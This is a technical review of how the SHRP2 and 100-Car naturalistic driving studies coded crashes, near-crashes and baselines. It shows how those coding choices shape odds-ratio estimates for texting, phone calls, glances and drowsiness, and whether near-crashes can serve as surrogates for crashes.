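The event starts when the *precipitating event* begins. This is the action or condition that made the crash or near-crash possible, here the braking of the car ahead. Coders identify it with a "but for" test, which asks whether the crash or near-crash would have happened without it. The participant's texting might also meet that test, so VTTI excludes distraction and fatigue and considers only what vehicles, people, animals and objects do. Coders also disregard fault, so if a speeding car hits one that crosses its path, the precipitating event is the crossing.

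The driver's reaction starts with the first look of alarm or surprise, or the first body movement that shows awareness. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) examined 46 SHRP2 crashes and 211 near-crashes in which the participant was behind another vehicle. In 17 percent of the crashes, the driver did not react.

The third moment is the first contact in a crash, or the point when the two parties are closest in a near-crash. Later researchers often align their data to this moment. Wu and colleagues used it as time zero when studying rear-end crashes. *ScVLM* (2024), which describes a computer model for interpreting video of crashes and near-crashes, uses clips that run from 2.5 seconds before the marked impact to 2.5 seconds after it, so if a coder marked the impact late, the clip starts and ends late.

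The event ends when the evasive maneuvers are over and everyone involved has stopped or gone back to normal driving.

### Why so much depends on the anchor point

VTTI uses the event start as the *anchor point*, and coders tie most of the other variables to it. They record the weather, the lighting, the traffic and the position of the driver's hands at that moment. They look for *secondary tasks*, which are activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating, from five seconds before the anchor point until the event ends. In the example, that is from 607.0 to 617.0 seconds.

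The window has to start early enough to show what the driver was doing when the danger arose. A driver who was texting as the brake lights came on may have dropped the phone by the time the cars were closest. The five-second length comes from the 100-Car study, whose event epochs ran from five seconds before the precipitating event to one second after it, according to *What Can Be Predicted from Six Seconds of Driver Glances?* (2016).

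Because the cutoff is fixed, small timing decisions can change what gets coded. If the participant had put the phone away at 606.5 seconds, just before the window opened at 607.0, the coder would record no texting. But if the coder had decided that the car ahead began slowing at 611.0, before its brake lights came on, the window would open at 606.0 and the texting would count. The cutoff also means the record doesn't show how long a task had lasted if it began before the window. If the participant had been typing since 600.0, the coder would still enter 607.0 as the start.

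Some events have no obvious anchor, such as when a driver dodges one hazard and immediately meets another. The coder anchors the event to the first hazard if the driver had no time to avoid the second, and to the second if there was plenty of time. When the hazard was there all along, such as a car stopped in the road, the event starts when the hazard first becomes visible in the forward video.

Rear-end events are easier to code, because the precipitating event usually coincided with the brake lights coming on. Even so, the National Academies found that the results changed a lot with the choice of time window around that moment. They used the odds ratio, which is the odds of a behavior in events divided by its odds in baselines. For crashes and near-crashes together, the odds ratio for looking away throughout a two-second window was 4.3 when the window was centered on the anchor and 2.1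 when it ran from three seconds to one second before the anchor. An analyst whose anchors were consistently two seconds too early could therefore find an odds ratio about half as large.

### The artificial anchor in a baseline

VTTI sampled baselines at random from each participant's driving, so the baselines had no precipitating event. Instead, VTTI placed an artificial anchor one second before the end of each baseline, and coders looked for secondary tasks in the last six seconds. That window covered five seconds before the anchor and one second after it, the same as in the 100-Car events.

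| Type of epoch | Anchor | Period searched for secondary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100-Car event | Start of the precipitating event | 5 seconds before to 1 second after |
| SHRP2 crash or near-crash | Start of the precipitating event | 5 seconds before until the event ends |
| SHRP2 baseline | 1 second before the end | The last 6 seconds |

VTTI supplies sensor data for a longer period, which Wali and Khattak put at about 20 seconds for a baseline and 30 for an event.

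The SHRP2 windows are unequal, so the coder in the example searches ten seconds of the near-crash but would search only six of a baseline. If drivers performed very brief tasks, such as reaching for a cup, at a constant rate, coders would find about two-thirds more of them in ten seconds than in six. The difference would be much smaller for long phone calls, which would usually fill either window. Drivers probably stop what they are doing once they notice the danger, which would reduce the bias. Analysts can avoid the problem by using the recorded start and end times to compare the same six seconds, as the National Academies did for glances.

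A period of six or ten seconds shows little about how a driver came to pick up the phone. Researchers therefore built another dataset from SHRP2, Naturalistic Engagement in Secondary Tasks. *The impact of road traffic context on secondary task engagement while driving* gives the longer time span as the dataset's main advantage over the public SHRP2 coding.

### The 75 variables

Hankey and colleagues sort the variables into three groups:

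- Event variables describe what happened, such as the precipitating event, the type of conflict, the evasive maneuver and who was at fault.
- Driver variables cover behavior such as speeding, signs of drowsiness or anger, up to three secondary tasks, hands on the wheel and seatbelt use.
- Environmental variables cover the road, the traffic, the light and the weather.

The coder also writes a short account of the event.

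Coders filled in only 37 of the variables for baselines, because most event variables don't apply when nothing has happened. But they also left out visual obstructions, such as a parked truck that blocks the view, so the baselines don't show how often drivers face them in ordinary driving. A researcher who wanted to know whether obstructions raise the risk would first have to code them in the baselines.

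Some variable names are misleading. "Driver impairments" includes alcohol and drowsiness, but also anger, deafness and using a wheelchair. Coders record "distracted" as a driver behavior only for events, and only if they believe a secondary task contributed, so a comparison of distraction in events and baselines has to use the secondary-task variables.

VTTI based much of the dictionary on the General Estimates System (GES), NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. VTTI had to change many definitions because NHTSA's coders worked from police reports written after the crash, whereas its own coders watched video recorded from inside one of the vehicles. For example, GES recorded a vehicle's position relative to a junction at the first harmful event, such as the collision, but VTTI records it at the start of the precipitating event. The same crash could therefore be coded as at an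 intersection in one database and short of it in the other.

The recordings had no continuous sound, so VTTI also had to drop some distinctions. In version 3.4, it combined hands-free phone calls with talking or singing that wasn't directed at anyone in the car, under the label "Talking/singing, audience unknown". Researchers therefore can't reliably tell a hands-free call from singing along to the radio.

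### Where drivers were looking

None of the 75 variables records where the driver was looking. Research teams that needed glance data had it coded separately. A later conference paper by Sarkar describes frame-by-frame gaze labels for all of the roughly 9,000 events and 32,000 baselines, so coders apparently added these labels after the original work.

The National Academies published the rules a University of Iowa team used to code glances for a SHRP2 project on rural curves. Coders reviewed about ten frames for each second of face video and chose a location for each glance, such as forward, left, the rearview mirror or the center console. They imagined a horizontal line through the middle of the steering wheel to separate glances at the instruments from glances at the lap. They ignored blinks and eye closures of up to ten frames, or about a second.

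Bright sun sometimes washed out the driver's whole face, night video was grainy, and sunglasses hid the eyes. Coders could often use head movements instead, but drivers can look down at a phone without moving their heads much. Glance data are therefore probably least reliable for small eye movements in poor light.

The National Academies counted the time the eyes spent moving between two places as part of the glance at the new location, following an international standard.

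### The coders and their checks

More than 100 trained people reviewed the flagged moments and coded the events and baselines. Most were part-time employees, many of them students at Virginia Tech. Coders needed a driver's license, so that they would have experience of the situations they were judging. New coders could work at most four hours a day, and experienced ones six, with a ten-minute break every hour.

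Training took about five days for baselines and ten for crashes and near-crashes, even for people who had coded video before. Trainees studied the dictionary, went through about 40 events that others had already coded, and then coded new ones while a senior colleague checked everything. The final test covered 10 events or 20 baselines, and trainees had to answer 90 percent of the questions correctly to pass. VTTI retrained those who failed and removed some who did not improve from the project.

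A second person reviewed the coding of every crash and near-crash. For baselines, reviewers checked all of a coder's work at first, then half, and sometimes only a quarter, as the coder became more accurate. If the coder and the reviewer disagreed, a third person decided. At the end, staff searched the data for impossible combinations, such as an intersection on an interstate highway.

### How well the coders agreed

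VTTI tested its coders six times, about two months apart. Supervisors first agreed on the right answers, and VTTI then counted how often each coder gave them. Each test after the first also repeated a few events from earlier tests, to check whether coders would code the same event the same way again.

| Measure | Crashes and near-crashes | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 88% | 92% |
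| Agreement with the coder's own earlier answers | 91% | 97% |
| Agreement with the experts on traffic density | 63% | 68% |
| The same, if one level too high or low counts as correct | 92% | 98% |

Hankey and colleagues call the overall scores satisfactory for such a complex task. But the score for events, 88 percent, is slightly below the mark trainees had to reach, and amounts to about nine wrong answers out of 75. The average also makes the coding look more reliable than it is on the difficult questions, because it includes easy ones. Few crashes involve a rollover or set off an airbag, so a coder who always answered "no" to those questions would nearly always be right.

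Coders agreed with the experts least often on traffic density, but most of their errors were only one level off. Hankey and colleagues recommend combining its seven levels into two or three. Errors are harder to fix for the participant's evasive maneuver, what each vehicle was doing beforehand, and the main driver behavior, where coders agreed with the experts only 70 to 80 percent of the time.

More worryingly, when coders saw the same event again, they chose the same precipitating event less than 80 percent of the time. A different choice doesn't necessarily change the anchor time, since a coder might choose "slowing" instead of "stopping" but mark the same moment. Hankey and colleagues counted times as correct if they were within 0.2 seconds, but they don't report separate scores for them. The agreement figure is also rough, because it comes from only 33 repeat codings by ten people.

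These tests measured people working alone. The second review must have removed some errors from the published events, but nobody knows how many.

### What coding errors do to later results

If coders make the same mistakes in events and baselines, a real difference between the two usually looks smaller than it is. Suppose drivers are texting in 20 percent of events and 10 percent of baselines, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. Now suppose coders miss a tenth of the texting and wrongly record it for 5 percent of the drivers who weren't texting. They would find texting in 22 percent of events and 13.5 percent of baselines, and the odds ratio would fall to about 1.8.

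Errors that differ between events and baselines can instead exaggerate a risk. If coders found all the texting in events but missed a fifth of it in baselines, the odds ratio would rise to about 2.9. Coders might miss more in baselines because they know when they are watching a crash and may look harder for a cause. The second review could add to the problem, since it covered every event but not every baseline.

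Bálint, Flannagan and colleagues (2020) considered this possibility in *Multitasking additional-to-driving*. They found that drivers did at least two secondary tasks, at the same time or one after the other, in 22 percent of crashes and near-crashes and 11 percent of baselines. When they merged related tasks, such as holding a phone and texting on it, the figures fell to 16 and 9 percent. The larger drop for events might mean that coders split one activity into more parts when they knew something had gone wrong, or that drivers really did more with their phones before crashes. Bálint and colleagues could not tell which. Multitasking was still more common in events than in baselines after the merging, so this kind of splitting can't explain all of the difference.

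### An international vocabulary

Other studies could use the same variable names with different meanings, which would make their results hard to compare. The International Organization for Standardization published a common vocabulary in ISO's *Naturalistic driving studies* (2018). It is based on the SHRP2 dictionary and copies large parts of it almost word for word, but it classifies events differently:

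- In a *trajectory conflict*, at least two parties are on course to collide.
- In a *single-vehicle conflict*, a vehicle loses control or gets too close to the edge of the road.
- In a *proximity conflict*, two parties come dangerously close without being on course to collide. For example, a distracted driver may pass just behind a cyclist whom the driver never saw.

The vocabulary also gives "rapid" a clearer meaning. It defines the urgency of a trajectory conflict as the response needed to avoid a crash, as a share of the strongest response possible. For example, a car traveling at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph) toward a stationary obstacle 40 meters ahead must slow by 5 meters per second squared to stop in time. If its brakes and tires can slow it by 8 on a dry road, it needs 63 percent of its capacity. If they can slow it by only 5.5 on a wet road, it needs 91 percent, and the event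 is much closer to the point where a crash becomes unavoidable. A near-crash is a conflict close to that point, whatever the driver did. This works better than judging the driver's maneuver, because some drivers brake harder than they need to. Coders still have to estimate urgency by eye, since they rarely have all the measurements.

Under the ISO definitions, hitting a low curb is not in itself a crash, so most of SHRP2's 637 low-risk tire strikes would not count as crashes. A crash rate based on these definitions is therefore not comparable with one based on all SHRP2 crashes. The definitions also don't cover triggers, the coding of distraction or the choice of baselines, so studies that use them can still differ in all three.

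### How many hours the coding took

The reliability tests give a rough idea of how long coding took. A test of seven crashes and near-crashes took 3.5 to 4 hours on average, or 30 to 34 minutes per event. A test of 20 baselines took just as long, or about 11 minutes per baseline.

| | Number in 2016 | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes and near-crashes | 4,254 | 30 to 34 minutes | 2,100 to 2,400 hours |
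| Baselines | 32,586 | 10.5 to 12 minutes | 5,700 to 6,500 hours |
| Together | 36,840 | | 7,800 to 8,900 hours |

That is about four years of full-time work for one person. This estimate comes from test conditions, and coders may have worked faster or slower on ordinary days. It leaves out training, second reviews, the separate coding of glances and the initial review of hundreds of thousands of flags. The total has also grown since then. *SynSHRP2* (2025), which presents a synthetic dataset made from the recordings, lists 6,924 near-crashes, and coding those alone at the same pace would take about 3,500 to 4,000 hours.

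Coders took about 11 minutes to code a baseline, in which they searched six seconds of driving for secondary tasks. That is nearly two minutes of work per second of driving, but much of the time probably went into describing the road and the weather, which they would not have to repeat for every second of a longer recording.

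## How baselines turned coded events into estimates of risk

Drivers check their mirrors often, so coders will find mirror checks in the seconds before many crashes. Hankey and colleagues use this example to explain why researchers can't identify a danger from crash videos alone. A researcher who watched only crashes might conclude that checking mirrors helps cause them, even though drivers do it just as often on trips where nothing happens.

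In 42 of the 46 SHRP2 rear-end crashes that the National Academies examined (91 percent), the driver looked away from the road ahead at least once in the 12 seconds before impact. Drivers also looked away in 88 percent of the comparison epochs from ordinary driving, so looking away at least once doesn't seem to explain the crashes by itself.

### How VTTI drew the baselines

VTTI picked baselines at random from each participant's driving, and the number was proportional to the time that person had spent driving faster than 5 mph. Every participant has at least one baseline, whether or not they crashed.

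A stopped driver can hardly cause a crash, so the 5 mph minimum keeps long stops out of the baseline sample. But the minimum could also make texting look somewhat more dangerous than it is. If another car hits a participant who is texting at a red light, the texting may count in the crash data, while no baseline can include texting at a standstill.

VTTI could not wait for all the recordings, so it drew each driver's baselines as soon as that driver's files were complete, before it knew how much the other drivers would drive. It later rebalanced the sample, which left 20,000 baselines in the right proportions and 12,586 additional ones. Hankey and colleagues recommend the balanced set for most comparisons. The additional baselines are for researchers who need sample size more than balance.

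Epidemiologists call this a *case-cohort* design. It compares cases with a random sample of everything they arose from. Here the cases are crashes, and the sample is drawn from all of the participants' driving above 5 mph.

### From counts to an odds ratio

Suppose coders have looked for texting in 500 crashes and 10,000 baselines (the numbers are invented).

| | Texting | Not texting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
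| Crashes | 50 (*a*) | 450 (*b*) | 500 |
| Baselines | 400 (*c*) | 9,600 (*d*) | 10,000 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of texting in crashes by the odds of texting in baselines:

Odds ratio = (*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *d*) = (50 ÷ 450) ÷ (400 ÷ 9,600) = 2.67

Because the baselines are a random sample of driving time, they show that drivers spent 4 percent of that time texting, while 10 percent of the crashes happened during texting. An hour of texting therefore had 2.67 times as many crashes as an hour without it. The table can't show how likely a crash is in either kind of hour, because the researchers chose how many baselines to code.

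Chance also affects the result. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of odds ratios that fit the data reasonably well, and if it includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference in risk. Its limits come from taking the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), and converting back. Here the interval runs from 1.96 to 3.63. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smallest count, the 50 crashes with texting. Doubling the number of baselines would narrow the interval only slightly, to 1.97 to 3.60, so more baselines help little unless the behavior is very rare.

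An odds ratio does not show how much a behavior matters for the total number of crashes. For that, researchers calculate the *attributable share*, the proportion of crashes that would not have happened without the behavior:

Attributable share = share of crashes with the behavior × (odds ratio − 1) ÷ odds ratio

In the example, this is 0.10 × 1.67 ÷ 2.67, or 6.25 percent. The counts give the same result. Drivers had 450 crashes in the 96 percent of driving time without texting. At that rate, they would have had about 19 in the other 4 percent, but they had 50, so about 31 of the 500 crashes are extra.

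A dangerous behavior can account for a small share of crashes if it is rare. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, lists an odds ratio of 2.56 for texting, browsing or entering a number on a phone, which drivers do 1.8 percent of the time. Those figures imply that less than 3 percent of crashes are attributable to these phone tasks.

The formula assumes that the behavior caused the extra crashes and that drivers would otherwise have done nothing but drive. If they would have eaten at the wheel instead, eliminating the behavior would prevent fewer crashes than the formula estimates.

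### Matching each crash to its own baseline

With random baselines, differences between drivers or roads can make a behavior look more dangerous than it is. A *case-crossover* design tries to remove such differences by comparing each crash with other driving by the same person in similar conditions.

For its study of rear-end events, the National Academies' team had one such baseline selected for each crash and near-crash, using 11 matching criteria. For example, the baseline had to come from the same driver and have similar traffic, speed, weather and daylight. In nearly four-fifths of cases, it also came from the same trip.

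The analysis uses only the pairs in which the two epochs differ. Suppose there are 200 crashes, each with one matched baseline. In 24 pairs the driver was texting only before the crash, and in 8 only in the baseline. The odds ratio is 24 ÷ 8, or 3. The other 168 pairs, in which the driver was texting both times or neither time, have no effect on the result, so even a large set of crashes can leave few useful pairs.

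| | Case-cohort (random baselines) | Case-crossover (matched baselines) |
|---|---|---|
| Can it show how common a behavior is? | Yes | No |
| Which questions can it answer? | Many, with the same baselines | Mainly those the matching was designed for |
| Stable differences between drivers | Can distort the result unless the analyst adjusts for them | Cancel out |
| Main difficulties | Roads, traffic and drivers may differ between crashes and baselines | Researchers must agree on what to match, and some crashes have no good match |

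VTTI chose the case-cohort design because its budget allowed only one large sample, and it wanted that sample to serve many research questions.

Matching is seldom perfect. In the National Academies' data, near-crashes occurred at intersections more often than their matched baselines. Matching can also hide a real effect. If drivers slow down while on the phone and this makes them safer, a comparison at equal speeds leaves out some of that benefit.

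Two analyses of the same recordings can give very different results. In a 100-Car analysis of risky driving behaviors, VTTI estimated an odds ratio of about 3 for drowsiness. *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data* reported 38.7, with an interval from 26.4 to 56.8. Matching baselines to events is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold difference by itself. Coders may also have judged drowsiness differently in the two sets of baselines.

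### What SHRP2's crashes showed about distraction and impairment

The broadest set of risk estimates comes from *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016), which used 905 crashes and no near-crashes. The 905 exclude low-risk tire strikes, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*.

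By VTTI's counts, about 70 percent of these crashes were minor, with little or no damage, so the results describe minor crashes better than serious ones. Dingus nevertheless called the crashes "high-severity" in Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016).

The team compared the crashes with what it called model driving, meaning baselines in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober.

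| Behavior or condition | Odds ratio compared with model driving |
|---|---|
| Any observable distraction | 2.0 |
| Any use of a handheld phone | 3.6 |
| Texting | 6.1 |
| Dialing | 12.2 |
| Talking on a handheld phone | 2.2 (interval 1.6 to 3.1) |
| Strong emotion, such as anger | Nearly 10 |
| Speeding | 12.8 |

A later count of the database, in Young's (2017) *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, allows a rough estimate for impairment as a whole, which includes drowsiness, alcohol and drugs. It found visible impairment in 58 of 834 crashes and 381 of 19,998 baselines, which gives an odds ratio of 3.8 (interval 2.9 to 5.1). The comparison group is all driving without visible impairment, including distracted driving.

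The team also reported, in TheScienceBreaker's *Distractions and emotions key factors in vehicle collisions*, that error, impairment or distraction was present in nearly 90 percent of the crashes. As with mirror-checking, a factor can be present without contributing. Dingus and colleagues found distraction in 68.3 percent of crashes, but Young's counts show that drivers were doing some secondary task in about 52 percent of baselines. With an odds ratio of 2.0, the share of crashes attributable to distraction is about 34 percent, half the share in which it was present.

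The result for speeding has a different problem because it includes driving too fast for the conditions, which coders must judge by eye. A car that has just slid off a wet road looks as if it was going too fast, but coders might not have noticed the same speed in an uneventful baseline. Young's counts are consistent with this. In crashes without a secondary task, the most common error was driving too fast for safety while under the speed limit, whereas in the baselines it was breaking the speed limit, which is easier to judge objectively.

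### Glances before rear-end crashes

Trent Victor and colleagues, who carried out the rear-end study for the National Academies, first checked an older finding from the 100-Car study. They added up how long each driver looked away from the road ahead between five seconds before the lead car braked and one second after. They compared drivers who looked away for more than two seconds in total with those who never looked away.

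| Study | Odds ratio with matched baselines | Odds ratio with random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 100-Car | 1.6 (1.3 to 2.0) | 2.1 (1.7 to 2.8) |
| SHRP2 rear-end events | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.6) | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.2) |

These figures combine crashes with near-crashes and mostly reflect the near-crashes, which are more numerous. But the results were similar across two studies and two kinds of baseline, which makes this one of the method's better-supported findings. Totals below two seconds did not clearly raise the risk in SHRP2.

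The timing of a glance mattered more than the total time spent looking away. The team also measured how much drivers looked away between three seconds and one second before the impact or closest approach. Looking away for that whole period had an odds ratio of 5.9 compared with looking ahead. This was the best single predictor the team found, and including where drivers had looked earlier barely improved the prediction.

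In many of the crashes, the driver looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close and looked back too late. The outcome depended on how long the glance lasted and how quickly the gap closed. Most of the crashes involved a glance shorter than two seconds. A long glance is riskier than a short one, but drivers make so many short glances that some coincide with sudden braking. Limiting glances to two seconds would therefore not make them safe, particularly for a driver who follows closely.

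Researchers are still refining these estimates. *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration* (2023) calculates them separately for different types of intersection and traffic control. It is meant to help engineers decide how long a driver-monitoring system should wait before warning a driver who has looked away.

### Texting is risky, but by how much?

All the main SHRP2 analyses found that texting raises the risk of a crash. The National Academies put the odds ratio at 5.6 for rear-end crashes and near-crashes, with an interval from 2.2 to 14.5. Dingus and colleagues found a similar ratio, 6.1, for crashes of all kinds.

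A matched comparison gave a much lower figure. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (2018) compared SHRP2 crashes with the same drivers' ordinary driving in similar conditions. The odds ratio for texting was 2.22 (1.07 to 4.63). For all tasks that require looking at and handling a phone, it was 1.83 (1.03 to 3.25). According to PropertyCasualty360's *Cell phone users twice as likely to be involved in* (2018), 65 crashes involved such a task, including 42 that involved texting.

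Part of the gap between 6.1 and 2.22 probably comes from differences between drivers. If people who text a lot also take other risks, a comparison with random baselines includes the effect of those risks in the estimate for texting. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety also had to leave out crashes for which it had no comparable driving by the same driver, and it warns that phone use may carry a different risk in conditions a driver rarely meets.

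The average also hides differences between crash types. For handling a phone, the foundation found an odds ratio of 7.77 for rear-end crashes, in which the participant generally played a clear role, and 3.15 for crashes in which the car ran off the road. The interval for rear-end crashes is very wide, from 1.65 to 36.56. The higher ratio for rear-end crashes makes sense, because a participant hit by another driver may have been texting without contributing to the crash.

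### The dispute over phone conversations

Estimates differ on whether talking on a phone raises or lowers the risk. Dingus and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.2, while the National Academies found 0.1 (0.01 to 0.7), which would mean that talking cuts the risk by 90%.

The lower figure comes from very little data. None of the 46 rear-end crashes happened during a phone conversation, but only two or three would be expected if talking had no effect, because drivers were talking in only about 5 percent of the matched baselines. The interval is about what would result from one pair suggesting higher risk and ten suggesting lower risk, so the result probably depends on roughly a dozen pairs.

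The National Academies consider several explanations for a real benefit. Conversation might keep sleepy drivers awake, but few drivers in the sample were drowsy. Their data best fit the explanation that people on the phone do fewer other things. Drivers on the phone looked away from the road ahead about as much as other drivers, but mostly at mirrors and windows, and rarely at objects in the car. That may help when the car ahead brakes but might not help a driver notice a red light, so the result may not apply to other kinds of crash.

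The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found that the estimated risk also depends on which crashes are counted. In *The relevance of crash type and severity when estimating crash risk*, the odds ratio for phone conversations was 1.21 (0.89 to 1.65) for all crashes, but 1.97 (1.37 to 2.83) when low-risk tire strikes were excluded. Drivers on the phone clipped curbs less often, if anything, which partly hid their higher rate of other crashes. IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* notes that these estimates are not adjusted for the driver or the conditions.

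Richard Young, a driving-safety consultant, thought Dingus and colleagues had chosen the wrong comparison. They had not published the four counts behind their odds ratio, so Young tried different filters on a later version of the database until his result matched theirs. The matching filters included drivers in the talking group who were also doing other things, such as adjusting the radio, but limited the comparison group to drivers doing no secondary task. Young then applied the same rule to both groups, in two different ways.

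| Comparison | Crashes: talking / comparison | Baselines: talking / comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingus and colleagues' method, as Young reconstructed it | 34 / 235 | 626 / 9,420 | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.2) |
| No other tasks in either group | 16 / 235 | 534 / 9,420 | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.0) |
| Other tasks allowed in both groups | 34 / 742 | 626 / 18,991 | 1.4 (0.95 to 2.0) |
| Talking plus another task, compared with no task | 18 / 235 | 92 / 9,420 | 7.8 (4.4 to 13.3) |

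This criticism is convincing. More than half of the drivers who crashed while talking were also doing something else, compared with 15 percent of those talking in baselines. The figure of 2.2 therefore mixes the risk of talking with the risk of other tasks, and it is measured against unusually attentive driving.

Young's correction may go slightly too far. Of the 22 additional tasks in those crashes, 9 involved the phone itself, such as holding it or dialing. Someone deciding whether to allow handheld calls might reasonably count these as part of the risk. Young's estimates are also too imprecise to show whether the risk rises or falls, since an interval from 0.7 to 2.0 is consistent with anything from a moderate benefit to a doubling of the risk.

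Young's other correction is weaker. Many records also contained driving errors, such as speeding or an improper turn. Young regarded these errors as a *confounder*, a separate cause of crashes that distorts the comparison, and deleted every record that contained one. The odds ratios fell to 0.94 (0.30 to 2.3) and 0.92 (0.45 to 1.7).

But a conversation might cause the error. If a driver on the phone misses a stop sign and crashes, deleting the record removes the kind of harm the study is looking for. Young argues that errors usually begin before the secondary task, but acknowledges that the database lacks the times needed to test this.

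Young's counts also suggest that errors could not have distorted the result much. To do so, they would have to be more common in ordinary driving when drivers are on the phone, but the rates were similar, at 9 percent of baselines with talking and 8 percent of those without any task. In the reconstructed data, the odds ratio for talking is about 2.3 among records with an error and 1.8 among those without. The Mantel-Haenszel weighted average of the two is 2.1, slightly below the original 2.2. Young reports a larger drop because he discarded the records with errors, including 23 of the 34 crashes with talking.

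Young (2017), in *Removing Biases from Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Secondary Tasks*, made the same two corrections for every secondary task in the SHRP2 paper, and most of the odds ratios fell below 1. Young concluded that single tasks don't raise the risk overall, and that the danger comes from combining tasks with each other or with driving errors. The high odds ratio for talking plus another task supports the claim about combining tasks, but the claim about driving errors depends on the doubtful treatment of errors.

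Young (2015), in *Revised Odds Ratio Estimates of Secondary Tasks*, calculated from the 100-Car data that crashes and near-crashes would increase by 24 to 34 percent if drivers gave up all secondary tasks. This calculation treats an odds ratio below 1 as proof that the tasks protect drivers. But drivers choose when to make a call or eat a snack, and many probably wait for an easy stretch of road. Secondary tasks would then be less common before crashes even if they had no effect on safety. Matching on traffic, speed and weather removes some of this difference, but it can't account for everything a driver notices before deciding to pick up the phone.

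## Whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes

Many risk estimates from naturalistic driving studies, such as the National Academies' estimates for glances before rear-end events, combine crashes with near-crashes. These estimates describe the risk of crashing only if near-crashes arise in much the same way as crashes. Researchers use the term *surrogate* for a frequent event that they study in place of a rare one.

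Even a very large study records so few severe crashes that researchers need surrogates, such as near-crashes. SHRP2 captured only 112 severe crashes. To study how drowsiness affects severe crashes on dark rural roads, a researcher would have to divide those 112 by type, lighting and the driver's condition, and might end up with two or three in each group. The 100-Car study had 69 crashes with complete data, and five of them involved an injury or an airbag deployment.

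The idea that small mishaps can reveal the causes of serious ones comes from industrial safety. In his 1959 book on industrial accidents, H. W. Heinrich described a triangle with one major injury at the top, 29 minor injuries below it and 300 unsafe acts at the bottom. The triangle is useful for prevention only if the events at all three levels have the same causes.

### Two conditions for a good surrogate

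VTTI tested the idea on its own 100-Car data. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, set two conditions:

1. Near-crashes and crashes have the same or similar causes.
2. The number of near-crashes is strongly associated with the number of crashes under different circumstances.

They explain the first condition with the example of a factory where machines injure workers' hands and objects falling from the roof kill people. Hand injuries are more common than deaths, but counting them won't help prevent the deaths, because making the machines safer doesn't stop objects from falling.

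Guo and colleagues could not test this condition directly, because counts of events don't show what caused them. Instead, they checked whether the same factors, such as distraction or a wet road, were present about as often in near-crashes as in crashes.

### Why the ratio has to be constant

The second condition has an ideal form, in which the ratio of crashes to near-crashes is the same whether or not the behavior under study is present. If it is, adding the near-crashes leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Let *a* be the number of crashes with the behavior and *b* the number without it, and let *c* and *d* be the same counts for baselines. Suppose there are *k* near-crashes for every crash in both groups. Adding them multiplies both *a* and *b* by 1 + *k*, which cancels out:

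Combined odds ratio = [*a*(1 + *k*) ÷ *b*(1 + *k*)] ÷ (*c* ÷ *d*) = (*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *d*)

Now suppose there are *k*₁ near-crashes per crash when the behavior is present and *k*₀ when it is absent. The terms no longer cancel:

Combined odds ratio = odds ratio for crashes × (1 + *k*₁) ÷ (1 + *k*₀)

Guo and colleagues illustrate both cases with invented numbers. Each starts with 15 crashes and adds 45 near-crashes.

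| | Distracted | Not distracted | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | 50 | 100 | |
| Crashes only | 10 | 5 | 4.0 (1.35 to 11.79) |
| With near-crashes, 3 per crash in both groups | 40 | 20 | 4.0 (2.13 to 7.52) |
| With near-crashes, 1.5 per crash if distracted and 6 if not | 25 | 35 | 1.43 (0.77 to 2.63) |

If the ratio is constant, the estimate stays at 4 and becomes more precise, but if the ratios are unequal, it falls to 4 × 2.5 ÷ 7, or 1.43. The interval is then narrower than for crashes alone, but the estimate is wrong, and a researcher would conclude that distraction makes no clear difference.

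A constant ratio also means that the behavior is equally common in crashes and near-crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers in the invented crashes were distracted. In the near-crashes, two-thirds were distracted in the first case but only one-third in the second. Researchers can therefore check whether the ratio is constant for each behavior separately, and near-crashes may be a good surrogate for crashes when studying one behavior but a poor one for another.

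### What the 100-Car data showed

Guo and colleagues compared the 69 crashes with 761 near-crashes and about 17,000 baselines. They counted how many of six factors, including distraction, poor lighting and heavy traffic, were present in each event. Crashes averaged 2.04 factors and near-crashes 2.14, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two differed clearly only in conflicts with a vehicle ahead, where crashes averaged 2.93 factors and near-crashes 2.27.

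The ratio varied with road conditions, however. There were about 13 near-crashes for every crash on dry roads, between 7 and 8 on wet roads, and only one on snow, where there were just four of each. Guo and colleagues suggest that poor conditions leave less room for mistakes, so an error a driver could correct on a dry road ends in a crash.

They nevertheless describe the association as strong, because the numbers of crashes and near-crashes on each road surface lay almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is weak support. People do most of their driving on dry roads, so dry roads will have the most crashes and the most near-crashes even if the ratio between the two varies a great deal from one surface to another.

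They then calculated odds ratios for five factors, first with crashes alone and then with near-crashes added.

| Factor | Crashes only | Crashes and near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94 to 12.87) | 4.32 (3.48 to 5.36) |
| Complex secondary tasks, such as dialing or reading | 5.58 (2.23 to 13.98) | 4.29 (3.11 to 5.91) |
| Wet, snowy or icy road | 3.11 (1.81 to 5.33) | 1.56 (1.28 to 1.90) |
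| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89 to 3.63) | 1.12 (0.87 to 1.44) |
| Darkness, dawn or dusk | 1.40 (0.86 to 2.28) | 1.21 (1.04 to 1.40) |

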